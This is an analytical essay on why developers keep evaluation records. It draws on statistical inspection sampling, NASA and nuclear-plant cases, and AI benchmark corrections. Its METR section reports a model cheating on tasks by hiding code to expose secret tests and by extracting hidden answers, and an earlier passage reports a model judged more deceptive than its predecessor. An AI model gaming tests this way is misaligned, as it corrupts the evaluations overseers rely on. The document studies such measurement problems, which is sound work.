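OpenAI disclosed what kind of behaviour had fallen short but said much less about the criterion. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. To compare them, OpenAI must have kept the older model's results or tested it again. An outsider cannot tell whether the company had fixed "the bar" as a number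 before the tests or judged the results afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its standards, so a release may still follow. If it does, nobody outside will know whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the bar, unless the company publishes the two tests and both sets of scores.

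Restraint also costs money, and OpenAI now wants its competitors to share that cost. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on limits they can revise as safeguards improve, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about eight, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

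InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Competitors could hardly rely on a shared limit based on such figures without sharing some of the records behind them.

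### Reasons not to keep everything

If a model succeeds at a weapons test, the transcript contains the instructions that worried the testers. This is a strong argument against publishing transcripts, but a weaker one against keeping them under restricted access. Anthropic uses a similar compromise for its Risk Reports. It may redact the public version for safety, privacy, legal or commercial reasons, but must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive it, but Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The change limits who could leak the report, but also who could notice an error in it.

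Restricted archives can still leak. For a small number of outputs, such as a complete and novel recipe for a pathogen, destruction may be the safer choice even though nobody could re-score the output. The developer can keep the score, a description of the content, and the names of two people who read it before deletion. Checkpoints can also be stolen, which would give the thief a working model. But a developer already has to guard its current models, which are usually more capable, so an encrypted offline copy of an old one should add little risk. A version that the developer has stripped of its safeguards for testing is an exception, because it might be more dangerous than any model on sale.

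Confidential review addresses most of the concern about trade secrets. Anthropic's rules let outside reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, and they also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. But review is required only if a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and has significant redactions, or if Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, asks for it. In February 2026 none of the company's models required it, and until reviews become routine, often nobody outside the company will have checked the confidential material.

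Most capability tests use invented tasks and involve no members of the public, so privacy is less of an obstacle to keeping records than it seems. It is a serious obstacle when the evidence includes real users' conversations or the names of trial volunteers. Removing names helps, but people reveal a great deal about themselves in a long conversation. A developer should therefore delete such data after a fixed period and keep only the counts and labels that supported its decision.

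The cost objection depends on what the developer has to pay for. If an evaluation has 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, the transcripts take up 8 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. Keeping them would cost 20 cents a month if storage is priced at $25 per terabyte a month. At the same price, a checkpoint with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes and would cost $50 a month. Neither cost is a burden for a company that trains such models.

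Using the records is much more expensive than storing them. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used in the Hugging Face investigation. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to re-running every old model after every change, but a weak one to storing transcripts. Stored records can also save work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded incident to test whether its new monitoring would have caught it. Anthropic aims to keep central logs of all its critical development work.

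Fixed retention periods are a sensible answer to several of these objections, but they have to be long enough. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0, and three of those revisions changed the wording of a capability threshold. If it had deleted the evidence for its 10 February decision on Opus 4.6 after 90 days, the transcripts would have been gone by mid-May, before the last two of those changes. For tests that contain no personal data, it would make more sense to start the period when the developer withdraws the model from use, since people may want to question the verdict for as long as anyone relies on it.

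## What re-inspection samples and old inspection data can prove

When the original measurements are gone, the strict and accommodating views differ on how much anyone can still establish. If mechanics can re-inspect every part, as the FAA required for the 787 sealant, there is little to dispute. The question is harder to settle when engineers can reach only some of the parts, or have only old inspection results for similar ones. But how much a sample proves depends partly on arithmetic, which both sides can accept.

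### How many clean parts are enough

Suppose inspectors choose n parts at random from a large batch and find no defects. If a fraction p of the batch is defective, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the defect rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes, so statisticians look for the rate at which its chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

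p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 59 clean parts the bound is 4.95%, so the sample supports the claim that under 5% of the batch is defective. A claim of under 1% needs 299 clean parts, and a claim of under 0.1% needs 2,995. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean parts, so a claim ten times as strict needs about ten times as many parts.

This method is wrong at most one time in 20. If exactly 1% of a large batch is defective, about 5% of random samples of 299 items will contain no defects, and engineers who draw one of those samples will wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%. If the sample contains even one defect, supporting the same claim requires a much larger sample.

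| Claim at 95% confidence | Sample needed with no finds | With one find | With two finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% defective | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% defective | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Under 0.1% defective | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Inspectors should set the sample size before they start. If they plan to check 299 parts but find a defect and keep checking more until the results look good, the real chance of error is higher than 5%.

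The formula holds only if inspectors choose the parts at random and detect every defect in the parts they choose. Random choice is difficult when some parts are out of reach. Suppose a plant has 1,000 welds, 200 of them under concrete, and inspectors check 299 of the other 800, chosen at random, and find no defects. They have good evidence that under 1% of the reachable welds are bad. But if welders hurried to finish the buried ones before the concrete was poured, 10% of those might be bad, and the rate for the whole plant would be at least 2%.

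Imperfect detection weakens the result. If the inspection finds a defect with probability d, the bound on the defect rate has to be divided by d. At 90% detection, 299 clean parts support "under 1.1%", and at 50% they support only "under 2%". If the method cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, no number of clean parts is evidence that such flaws are absent.

Small batches need a different calculation. Suppose nobody recorded the flaw sizes in a batch of 60 pressure vessels. If the engineers check 38 at random and all are sound, they can be 95% confident that fewer than three of the 60 are bad. To be 95% confident that none is bad, they have to check 57, so it makes sense to check all 60.

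A sample also estimates the defect rate but doesn't identify the bad parts outside the sample. If under 0.1% of 100,000 bolts are defective, there could still be nearly 100 bad ones, and nobody would know where they are. This gives people who favor strict re-checking a good reason to reject sampling when one bad part could kill people, though the reason is weaker when the structure can safely lose a few bolts.

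### NASA's method for dropping an inspection

SpaceX suggested to NASA that certain machined metal parts might not need inspection, because past inspections had found so few flaws. The company wanted to save time and money, and it argued that unnecessary rework has its own risks. It had no formal proposal and had not analysed its inspection data quantitatively. *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE) Fracture* (Leser, Parker and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to estimate the risk that NASA would take on by agreeing.

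They considered fracture-critical parts, whose failure from a crack could be catastrophic. Such a part fails in service if it has a dangerous flaw, the inspection misses the flaw, and the flaw then grows to failure. The chance of failure is the product of three probabilities:

P(F, D₀, A) = P(A) × P(D₀|A) × P(F|D₀, A)

P(A) is the probability that a flaw of a given size exists. P(D₀|A) is the probability that inspectors miss it, and P(F|D₀, A) is the probability that the part fails if they miss it.

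Under NASA's normal rules, nobody needs to know P(A). Engineers calculate the critical initial flaw size, which is the largest flaw that the part should survive for its whole service life under worst-case assumptions. Inspectors then use a method that reliably detects flaws of that size or smaller. Small flaws are very unlikely to cause failure and inspectors are very unlikely to miss large ones, so the product of the probabilities is tiny whether flaws are common or rare.

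If NASA drops the inspection, every flaw goes undetected, so P(D₀|A) becomes 1. The risk rises by a factor of 1/(1 − POD), where POD is the probability of detection. The increase is at least tenfold if the inspection would have caught 90% of dangerous flaws, and a hundredfold if it would have caught 99%. Leser and colleagues argued that the risk increases if dangerous flaws can exist at all, disagreeing with SpaceX, which had maintained that an inspection adds no reliability if there are none to find. How much the increase matters depends on how often such flaws exist, so engineers now have to estimate P(A) from past inspections.

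SpaceX gave the team access to its production database. The test case was bolt holes, which a computer-controlled machine had drilled and inspectors had checked with an eddy-current probe. After cleaning the data, the team had 33,630 inspections over three years, with six crack-like finds. That is a rate of about 0.018%. To get the upper bound, they looked for the rate p at which six or fewer finds would have a 5% chance:

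Σ C(33,630, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(33,630 − k) = 0.05, summed over k = 0 to 6

The solution is p = 0.00035, or 0.035%, which NASA rounds to 0.04%. If the sample has no finds, the sum has only the k = 0 term, and the equation reduces to the formula for a clean sample.

NASA expresses this as a number of "nines" of reliability, which is −log₁₀ of the failure probability. A failure probability of 0.001 means 99.9% reliability, or three nines. A probability of 0.0004 gives 3.4 nines, which NASA would normally report as three. Inspecting 100,000 holes with the same rate of finds would raise the figure only to about 3.5, and even unlimited data would not raise it to four because the observed rate is already above 0.01%.

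The 0.04% applies to one hole, and the parts in the study had on the order of 100 holes each. If flaws occur independently and each hole has a 0.035% chance of one, a part with 100 holes has about a 3.5% chance of at least one flawed hole. Anyone using the result to approve a whole part therefore has to calculate the risk across all its holes, which is much higher than the risk for one hole.

### The 5,000-inspection minimum and the stable process

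Leser and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 past inspections before using the method. With one find in 5,000 inspections, the upper bound is 0.095%, just within the 0.1% limit for three nines. With two finds it is 0.126%, which leaves only two nines, and the team regards that as a significant increase in risk for human spaceflight. Along with the 5,000-inspection minimum, the full study gives a rate of finds below 0.02%. A shorter account, NASA's *NESC Develops Method for Estimating Risk When Reducing NDE*, gives 0.04% instead. The full study's figure appears to be the right one, because two finds in 5,000 is a rate of 0.04% and would miss the three-nines limit.

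NASA notionally assumes that a part that meets all the agency's rules has less than a one-in-a-million chance of structural failure, although nobody usually demonstrates this by test or analysis. Showing it from inspection results alone would take about three million inspections without finding a defect. The team therefore expects that dropping an inspection means accepting a higher risk, even when past inspections have found no defects.

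Past inspections are evidence about other parts only if the metal, the drilling and the inspection technique were all stable while the data accumulated and remain so afterwards. If the factory changes its process, even to improve it, the count has to start again. Dropping the inspection also removes one way the factory would notice a change, so Leser and colleagues want NASA to consider other checks on the process in its place.

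The team's own data show how hard the condition is to meet. Their first database search returned 54,807 inspections with a rejection rate above 2%, more than 100 times the final figure. Some entries were duplicates or unfinished forms, and others were for holes that nobody proposed to stop inspecting. The team discarded the first two years of data because reporting was not yet standardised and the drawings were changing more often. SpaceX verified that the process had been stable in the remaining three years, but the team did not review this independently.

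The count of six itself depended on judgement. Inspectors first rejected 85 holes. Under SpaceX's procedure, workers then honed (smoothed) each one and tested it again. Five failed the second test. Another passed only after workers had removed too much metal, and the team counted it as a flaw because nobody could tell whether it had been cracked. They treated the other 79 as false alarms from debris or rough surfaces. That is probably right for most of them, but honing could also remove a very shallow crack. Without the inspection, nobody would hone those holes, and any such crack would remain. If all 85 counted as flaws, the upper bound would be about 0.30%, more than eight times the bound for six.

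All six finds were on one of the three types of part. Leser and colleagues thought this might be a sign that the types should not be combined, but found it hard to tell from so few finds. The three types had similar numbers of holes, so if they all had the same rate of flaws, the chance of six independent finds landing on a single type would be roughly 1 in 240. It seems more likely that the one type was worse, or that the six flaws had a common cause such as a worn drill. That type alone had six finds in 12,118 holes, which gives an upper bound of just under 0.1%.

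The method was designed for future parts, but the same reasoning could apply to parts that a factory has already made without keeping inspection records, if it made them by the same stable process. It would not help with the welds at Palisades, because Leser and colleagues exclude welds, castings, forgings and 3D-printed parts as too variable.

### What the missing flaw sizes cost

The SpaceX database recorded rejections but not flaw sizes. The team wanted the probability of a flaw larger than the critical size, but could estimate only the probability of a flaw large enough to detect. They had to assume that every detectable flaw was larger than the critical size and would destroy the part. These assumptions are cautious, possibly very cautious, because a detectable flaw may be much smaller than the part can tolerate.

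If the database had contained reliable sizes, and all six flaws had been below the critical size, there would have been no dangerous flaw in 33,630 holes. The upper bound would then have been 0.009% per hole, just over four nines instead of three. An engineer could also have fitted a distribution to the sizes to estimate how often a larger flaw should occur, even though none had appeared.

To record flaw sizes on its form, SpaceX would first have had to calibrate the eddy-current probe's signal against flaws of known size, so that the signal could be read as a length or depth. Still, an organisation that thinks it may later want to relax an inspection has a clear reason to do this calibration while it is still inspecting.

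### Re-analysing NASA's old detection tests

A calculation that depends on what inspectors can detect is only as reliable as the tests that measured their ability to detect it. NASA publishes standard flaw sizes for common inspection methods, such as ultrasound and X-ray. Trained and certified inspectors may assume, without being individually tested, that they can find flaws of these sizes. NASA requires a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. An inspector who finds 29 out of 29 flaws of a given size meets this requirement, because the clean-sample formula gives an upper bound of 9.8% on the chance of missing one.

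Engineers use the standard flaw sizes in most fracture analyses for human spaceflight. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) investigates where these sizes came from. People at NASA believed they came from tests by the main Space Shuttle contractors. An engineer named Bishop combined and analysed the test results in 1973 to try to find the flaw size at which 95% of inspectors would meet the 90% requirement.

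Bishop's data had survived, including the dimensions of the test flaws and which ones the inspectors had found, so Parker and colleagues could reanalyse it with methods from a 2009 military handbook. They found that Bishop's simpler methods had overstated how well the inspectors had performed, and that he had also made mathematical errors.

None of NASA's standards gave the sources of the original sizes or explained later changes to them. The team interviewed people who had worked on the documents in the 1970s and learned that some values came from Bishop's analysis, some from undocumented engineering judgement, and some from other, unidentified data. Most published sizes differed from those that Bishop's definition would give for the original shuttle data.

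NASA had also never written down how to run and analyse such a study, so it had no established way to set a standard size for a new inspection method or to revise an old size as instruments improved. Parker and colleagues used what they had learned to write a guidebook for future studies. Their survey is the first document to bring together the evidence behind the existing sizes.

They note that many NASA programmes have used the sizes successfully. That is some reassurance, but a wrong size does harm only when a part has a flaw near the limit and an inspector misses it. If such flaws are as rare as the ones in SpaceX's bolt holes, decades without a failure are weak evidence that the sizes are right. The surviving data were much more useful, because anyone could apply a better method to them 49 years later.

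### Re-checking the inspectors at Byron

Early in 1982, when the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois was largely built, an NRC team found faults in how the contractors had assessed and certified the people who inspected their work. The team found no serious construction defects, but unqualified inspectors might have overlooked some. An appeal board's decision, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*, describes how the plant's owner, Commonwealth Edison, dealt with the problem.

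The company drew a sample of the inspectors. Properly certified colleagues then re-inspected all the accessible safety-related work that each sampled inspector had approved in the first 90 days. An inspector qualified if the second inspector agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions. For visual examination of welds, which takes more judgement, the pass mark was 90%. If he failed, the company checked his work from the next 90 days. If he failed again, it re-inspected all his remaining accessible work of that kind and enlarged the sample of inspectors by half.

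The NRC's licensing board refused an operating licence in January 1984, before the final results were available. An appeal board agreed that the licence could not yet be granted but sent the case back for the licensing board to consider the results. The new hearing focused on Hatfield Electric, the piping contractor Hunter, and Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory. NRC staff testified that the programme covered both the laboratory's own first inspections and its checks on other inspectors' work.

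Every sampled inspector from the three firms met the 95% mark, but five failed on welds they had inspected in their first 90 days, one each from Hatfield and Hunter and three from the laboratory. Four of the five had done no later inspections, so the company tested other inspectors in their place, who passed. The fifth also failed on work from his second 90 days. The company re-inspected the rest of his accessible work and extended the check to every laboratory inspector who had examined accessible welds, all of whom passed. The licensing board authorised the licence in October 1984, and the appeal board upheld the decision in December.

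A pass at Byron is weaker evidence of an inspector's competence than it appears. The second inspectors checked only work that the first had accepted, so if 97% of all the work was sound, an inspector who approved everything without looking would have scored 97%. A high score could mean that the inspector was good or that the electricians and pipefitters were. This may not matter much for the plant's safety, because either explanation implies that most of the accepted work was sound. The five failures also show that the test could find problems.

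Local groups opposed to the licence, including the Rockford League of Women Voters, objected that the programme had not ruled out that inspectors had missed dangerous defects. The appeal board replied that this was the wrong question because the doubt about the inspectors had arisen from certification papers, not from a missed defect. If the inspectors were competent, it said, one could presume that they had found any significant defects. One of the groups' witnesses argued that inspectors become bored, so their first 90 days might be their best. The boards considered this irrelevant to whether the inspectors had been qualified at the start, and also thought he had too little evidence for it.

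The appeal board's answer is reasonable on its own terms, but it narrows what the programme established. A programme that accepts 5% or 10% disagreement allows for the fact that competent people miss things, so safety depended heavily on what the disagreements were about. Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed the plant, evaluated all the discrepancies except some Hatfield welds, which it sampled, and found none that mattered to the design. Workers repaired every discrepancy that exceeded the limits in the mechanical engineers' code, and the company either repaired the others or accepted them as they were. Another witness for the groups wanted an independent firm to do the evaluation, or criteria fixed beforehand. The board excluded his testimony, and the appeal board saw no harm in this because another witness had made much the same points.

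Commonwealth Edison also presented statistical estimates of the quality of the work, but it relied on engineering judgement to conclude that the work was adequate. That was probably wise, because the formula for randomly chosen welds did not apply to a sample of inspectors and their early work that excluded inaccessible work.

### Thousands of flaws missing from the acceptance records

The acceptance records for the Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2 were complete enough for them to operate for about three decades. In June 2012, inspectors at Doel 3 looked for cracks just beneath the inner lining of the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the reactor core. According to the International Expert Review Board's *Doel 3* (2013), they found none but detected many flaws lying nearly parallel to the surface. In September, inspectors found the same kind of flaw at Tihange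 2. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2* later gave a total of 16,196 flaws for the two vessels.

Belgium's nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), looked for the flaws in the manufacturing files. According to FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange* (2013), the final inspection reports did not mention them, although they would have been detectable at that stage. The files alone could not confirm that the flaws dated from manufacture. Either the factory's inspectors had missed them or left them out, or the flaws had appeared later, which would have been much more worrying. FANC did not ask for more work on the files because investigators had already used everything available.

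The manufacturer had tested the surfaces magnetically before adding the lining and had reported no flaws. But FANC (2013) points out that this test detects only flaws at right angles to the surface, so it would normally miss flaws parallel to it.

FANC concluded from the metal itself that the most likely cause was hydrogen flaking, internal cracking caused by too much hydrogen left in a large piece of steel during steelmaking. The operator, Electrabel, could not make the original acceptance valid, so it made a new case for accepting the vessels with their flaws. AIB-Vinçotte (2013), the authorised inspection body, records that Electrabel relied on a provision of the mechanical engineers' code that allows acceptance by analysis.

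Before either reactor could restart, FANC required Electrabel to re-analyse part of the Tihange scan data, test samples of flaked steel, and show that no critical flaws were likely where the probes could not reach. Electrabel also had to pressurise both vessels without instruments recording any new or growing cracks. To check the ultrasonic method, investigators cut up a block from a rejected steam generator, the only available component with the same kind of flaw, and confirmed that the method had correctly found and sized the flaws in the block. The reactors restarted in June 2013.

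Within a year, two results cast doubt on the new case. Tests in February 2014 suggested that the ultrasonic method had not characterised the flaws accurately, and in March a piece of the steam generator block became more brittle under radiation than expected. Electrabel shut both reactors down again. As at Palisades, the case depended partly on substitute steel, and investigators now had to decide whether the vessels would behave the same way. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange* (2015) treats the block as an outlier but accepts calculations that, as a precaution, include its extra brittleness.

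A second inspection in 2014 reported significantly more flaws than the first, mainly because inspectors had lowered the threshold for reporting a signal and used a more sensitive probe. When analysts applied the same settings and thresholds to the data from both years, they found no evidence of growth. They could make this comparison because Electrabel had kept the 2012 data and the list of flaws that exceeded the 2012 threshold. Someone who had only the two totals might have concluded that the flaws were multiplying.

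The reactors had run for only about nine months between the two inspections, so the comparison shows little about slow growth over decades. Two professors had proposed that hydrogen from the cooling water could collect in the flaws and make them grow. FANC asked a group of Belgian scientists to examine the idea and afterwards ruled it out. The only remaining theoretical cause of growth was fatigue from repeated changes in load, which would have a limited effect.

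FANC allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. A cautious first analysis had found more than 99.75% of the flaw configurations harmless, and FANC accepted Electrabel's more detailed analysis of the rest. Oak Ridge did its own calculations and confirmed that the vessels were sound. The International Expert Review Board's *Doel 3* (2015) includes a minority concern about whether the safety margins were adequate. FANC required another full inspection after the next operating cycle and then at least every three years.

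ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Belgian Doel-3 and Tihange-2 Back in the News* reports that nine plants in the United States also had vessels or vessel sections from the same Rotterdam manufacturer, and that records and analysis were judged sufficient to rule out a safety problem. The analysis may well have justified that conclusion. But the final inspection reports for Doel 3 and Tihange 2 had not mentioned any hydrogen flakes, so the American plants' records could add little unless they came from tests able to detect flakes and from inspectors who reported what they found.

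## Whether an AI evaluation can be re-scored or run again

An AI developer can load a saved checkpoint and test it again, but nobody could send the reactor vessel at Doel 3 back to the factory for a second acceptance inspection. Some people argue from this difference that old evaluation records matter little, because a developer that changes a threshold or repairs a test can run the old model through the revised evaluation and disregard the old results.

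An AI evaluation can be re-scored or run again after some changes but not others. Re-scoring requires the old transcripts, but the model need not still exist. Running the evaluation again doesn't require the old transcripts, but the checkpoint, the prompts, the tools and the software that connects them must all be available in much the same state as before. Which one an evaluator needs depends on what has changed.

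| What the evaluator changes | The least it needs to update an old score |
|---|---|
| The statistics that turn results into a headline figure | Pass or fail for each run |
| The set of tasks, by dropping a faulty one | The result on each task |
| The answer key or the grading program | The answers the model submitted |
| The treatment of cheating or refusals | Transcripts, or reliable labels made from them |
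| The wording of a task | A re-run |
| The time, computing budget or tools the model gets | A re-run |

Where re-scoring is possible, it is usually the better choice. Kirgis and colleagues point out that reading old logs costs far less than running more evaluations. It also gives a cleaner comparison, because the evaluator marks the same runs both ways, so only the marking can have changed the score. (If an AI model does the marking, it may give the same answer different marks on different days, which is why they want the log to include the grader's input, instructions and decision.)

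Re-scoring can also measure qualities the original test did not, such as whether the airline agents in τ-Bench gave in to pressure. As another example, Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would have rejected half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The best illustration is a measurement of a model's time horizon that came out three ways. METR reports this horizon as a measure of how difficult a task the model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. It doesn't mean the model works for that long.

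METR gives the model 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and hacking, several times each. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above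 270 hours, while discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

METR needed a record of each run to score cheating in all three ways, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times and passes three times, twice by cheating. Its success rate is 1 in 6 if cheating counts as failure, 3 in 6 if it counts as success, and 1 in 4 if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. Someone who has only the first rate cannot work out the other two. If the model had cheated in all six runs, discarding them would leave no runs to score, and METR reports that this happened on several of its informative long tasks.

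A list of runs marked "passed", "failed" and "cheated" would have been enough to calculate the three figures, but not to check them. METR flags suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. A better detector might find cheating that this process missed, but only someone with the transcripts could use it.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend. It did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That seems a reasonable way to handle such a wide range of figures, but the verdict therefore depended on evidence other than the test METR had set out to run.

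The range also shows how much the scoring rule can affect whether a model meets an acceptance criterion. If a developer had promised to act at 40 hours, Sol would have been well under the limit by one rule and over it by the other two. METR settled on its rule before it tested Sol, so it did not choose the rule to get the lowest figure. But counting cheating as failure makes most sense when measuring how much honest work a model can do. It makes less sense when measuring how much damage a model could do, because the ability to get round restrictions is then relevant.

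No scoring rule can show what Sol would have done without cheating. It may have been able to solve those tasks properly, or it may have cheated because it couldn't. To find out, METR would have to run the model again with different instructions. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat.

### When the yardstick was wrong

Evaluators made at least three notable corrections to their measures in the first half of 2026, and the corrections needed quite different records.

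METR's correction was the simplest. METR (2026) explained on 20 March that its software had been adding a penalty to the curve fit, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. After METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. METR needed only a table of tasks, human times and results, so it did not have to run any model again or read any transcripts. It also publishes its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can try other curves, and at least one has.

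But a correction like this can loosen a safety limit without anyone changing it. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards when a model's horizon reaches 12 hours, and a model's measured horizon is 14 hours. After the fix, the measurement drops to 11.2 hours, below the limit. The new result is right if the developer chose 12 hours because of what humans can do in that time. But if it chose 12 because a worrying earlier model had scored about that much under the old method, it should lower the limit as well. The developer can tell which applies only if someone recorded why the limit was set at 12.

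The same post shows how sensitive such figures are to a few results. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where the test has few tasks to constrain it. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

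METR could improve its measure further without running any old model again. When it announced the current task set in January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). If it paid experts to do the other 26, it could use their times to refit every model's curve to the old results.

In April, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, corrected the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, a model has to work out the rules of small puzzle games without instructions. Its score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human. ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reports, and the scoring squares the ratio of the action counts to penalise trial and error. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*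 explains that one player's lucky early choice could make the baseline unfairly strict. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%.

Suppose a model finished a level in 40 actions, the second-best human needed 10 and the median human needed 20. The old score, based on the second-best human, is (10/40)², or about 6%. The new score, based on the median human, is (20/40)², or 25%. If the number of actions is on file, an evaluator can calculate the new score without running the model again. A re-run would be necessary only if evaluators had also used the old baseline to decide when to stop the model, because a run that ended early might have succeeded under a looser limit.

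ARC Prize could make this change because it had kept the results of all its human players, not just the second-best result it used as the baseline. If it had kept only the baseline, it would have needed new players. Everyone in its study saw each game once and had one attempt, so the original players could not have made another first attempt.

ARC Prize puts the net effect at half a percentage point for humans and AI alike and calls it marginal. It doesn't break the figure down by model or state whether it ran any model again. Half a point would be a large relative change for the leading models, all of which had scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that the organisation also issued new versions of 15 games, all among the 25 public ones, on the same day, 14 April. An evaluator could feed a model's recorded moves into the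 new version of a game, but if the game responded differently at any point, the model might have chosen another move, and only a re-run would show which. The changelog gives an identifying code for each old and new version, so a reader can tell which version of a game a score refers to.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath needed both re-scoring and re-running. In January, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, found faults in two problems in its hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grader was at fault in one of them, so Epoch re-scored the models' existing answers. Five models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, had answered correctly. The other problem was wrongly stated. Because the existing answers were to a different question, Epoch ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two solved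 it.

With 48 private problems in the tier, each correct answer was worth about two percentage points. The 10% cut-off saved money and probably changed little, since a weak model is unlikely to solve a problem that most strong models fail. But it meant only the better models could gain from the correction.

Epoch's June correction was much larger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems, and the changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of the original 350. Epoch could delete the old marks for the 12 removed problems, but whether it could re-mark the old answers to the other 135 would have depended on whether the fault was in the answer key or in the question, which the changelog does not specify. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects Epoch's posts, Epoch filled in new scores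 for a selection of notable models, with others to follow. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch probably had to run models again for at least part of the work, since re-marking old answers would have been easy enough to do for every model. Models outside the selection have only their old scores, which should not be compared with the new ones.

An earlier change at Epoch required new runs. In November 2025, Epoch multiplied the number of tokens a model could use by ten because models kept running out, and it re-ran a selection of recent strong models. A transcript that stops at the old limit cannot show what the model would have done next. This could matter a good deal in safety testing, since Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that hacking agents keep improving as their budget grows by factors of ten.

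### What defeats a re-run

The most obvious obstacle to running an evaluation again is that the model may no longer be available. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol over the internet, including a version without its usual safeguards, and let METR see its unedited reasoning. METR never held the weights. If OpenAI switched those versions off, only OpenAI could repeat the test, however carefully METR had kept its own files.

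Repeating an evaluation requires the original software around the model as well as its weights, because changing that software can change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Someone who re-ran an old model with new software could easily mistake such a gap for a change in the model, or conclude that the original testers were careless. This risk justifies Epoch's practice of raising its benchmark's version number even when it only updates Inspect, the program that runs the tests.

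The connection to the model can fail too. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems hit network errors or timeouts. Epoch generally had to mark these as wrong, and the model scored 2%, or one problem. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Because Epoch had recorded the errors, re-scoring could establish this range, but it could not narrow it. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, errors had affected 21 of 290 problems on the easier tiers. A later re-run had no such errors, so it was clearly the better evidence.

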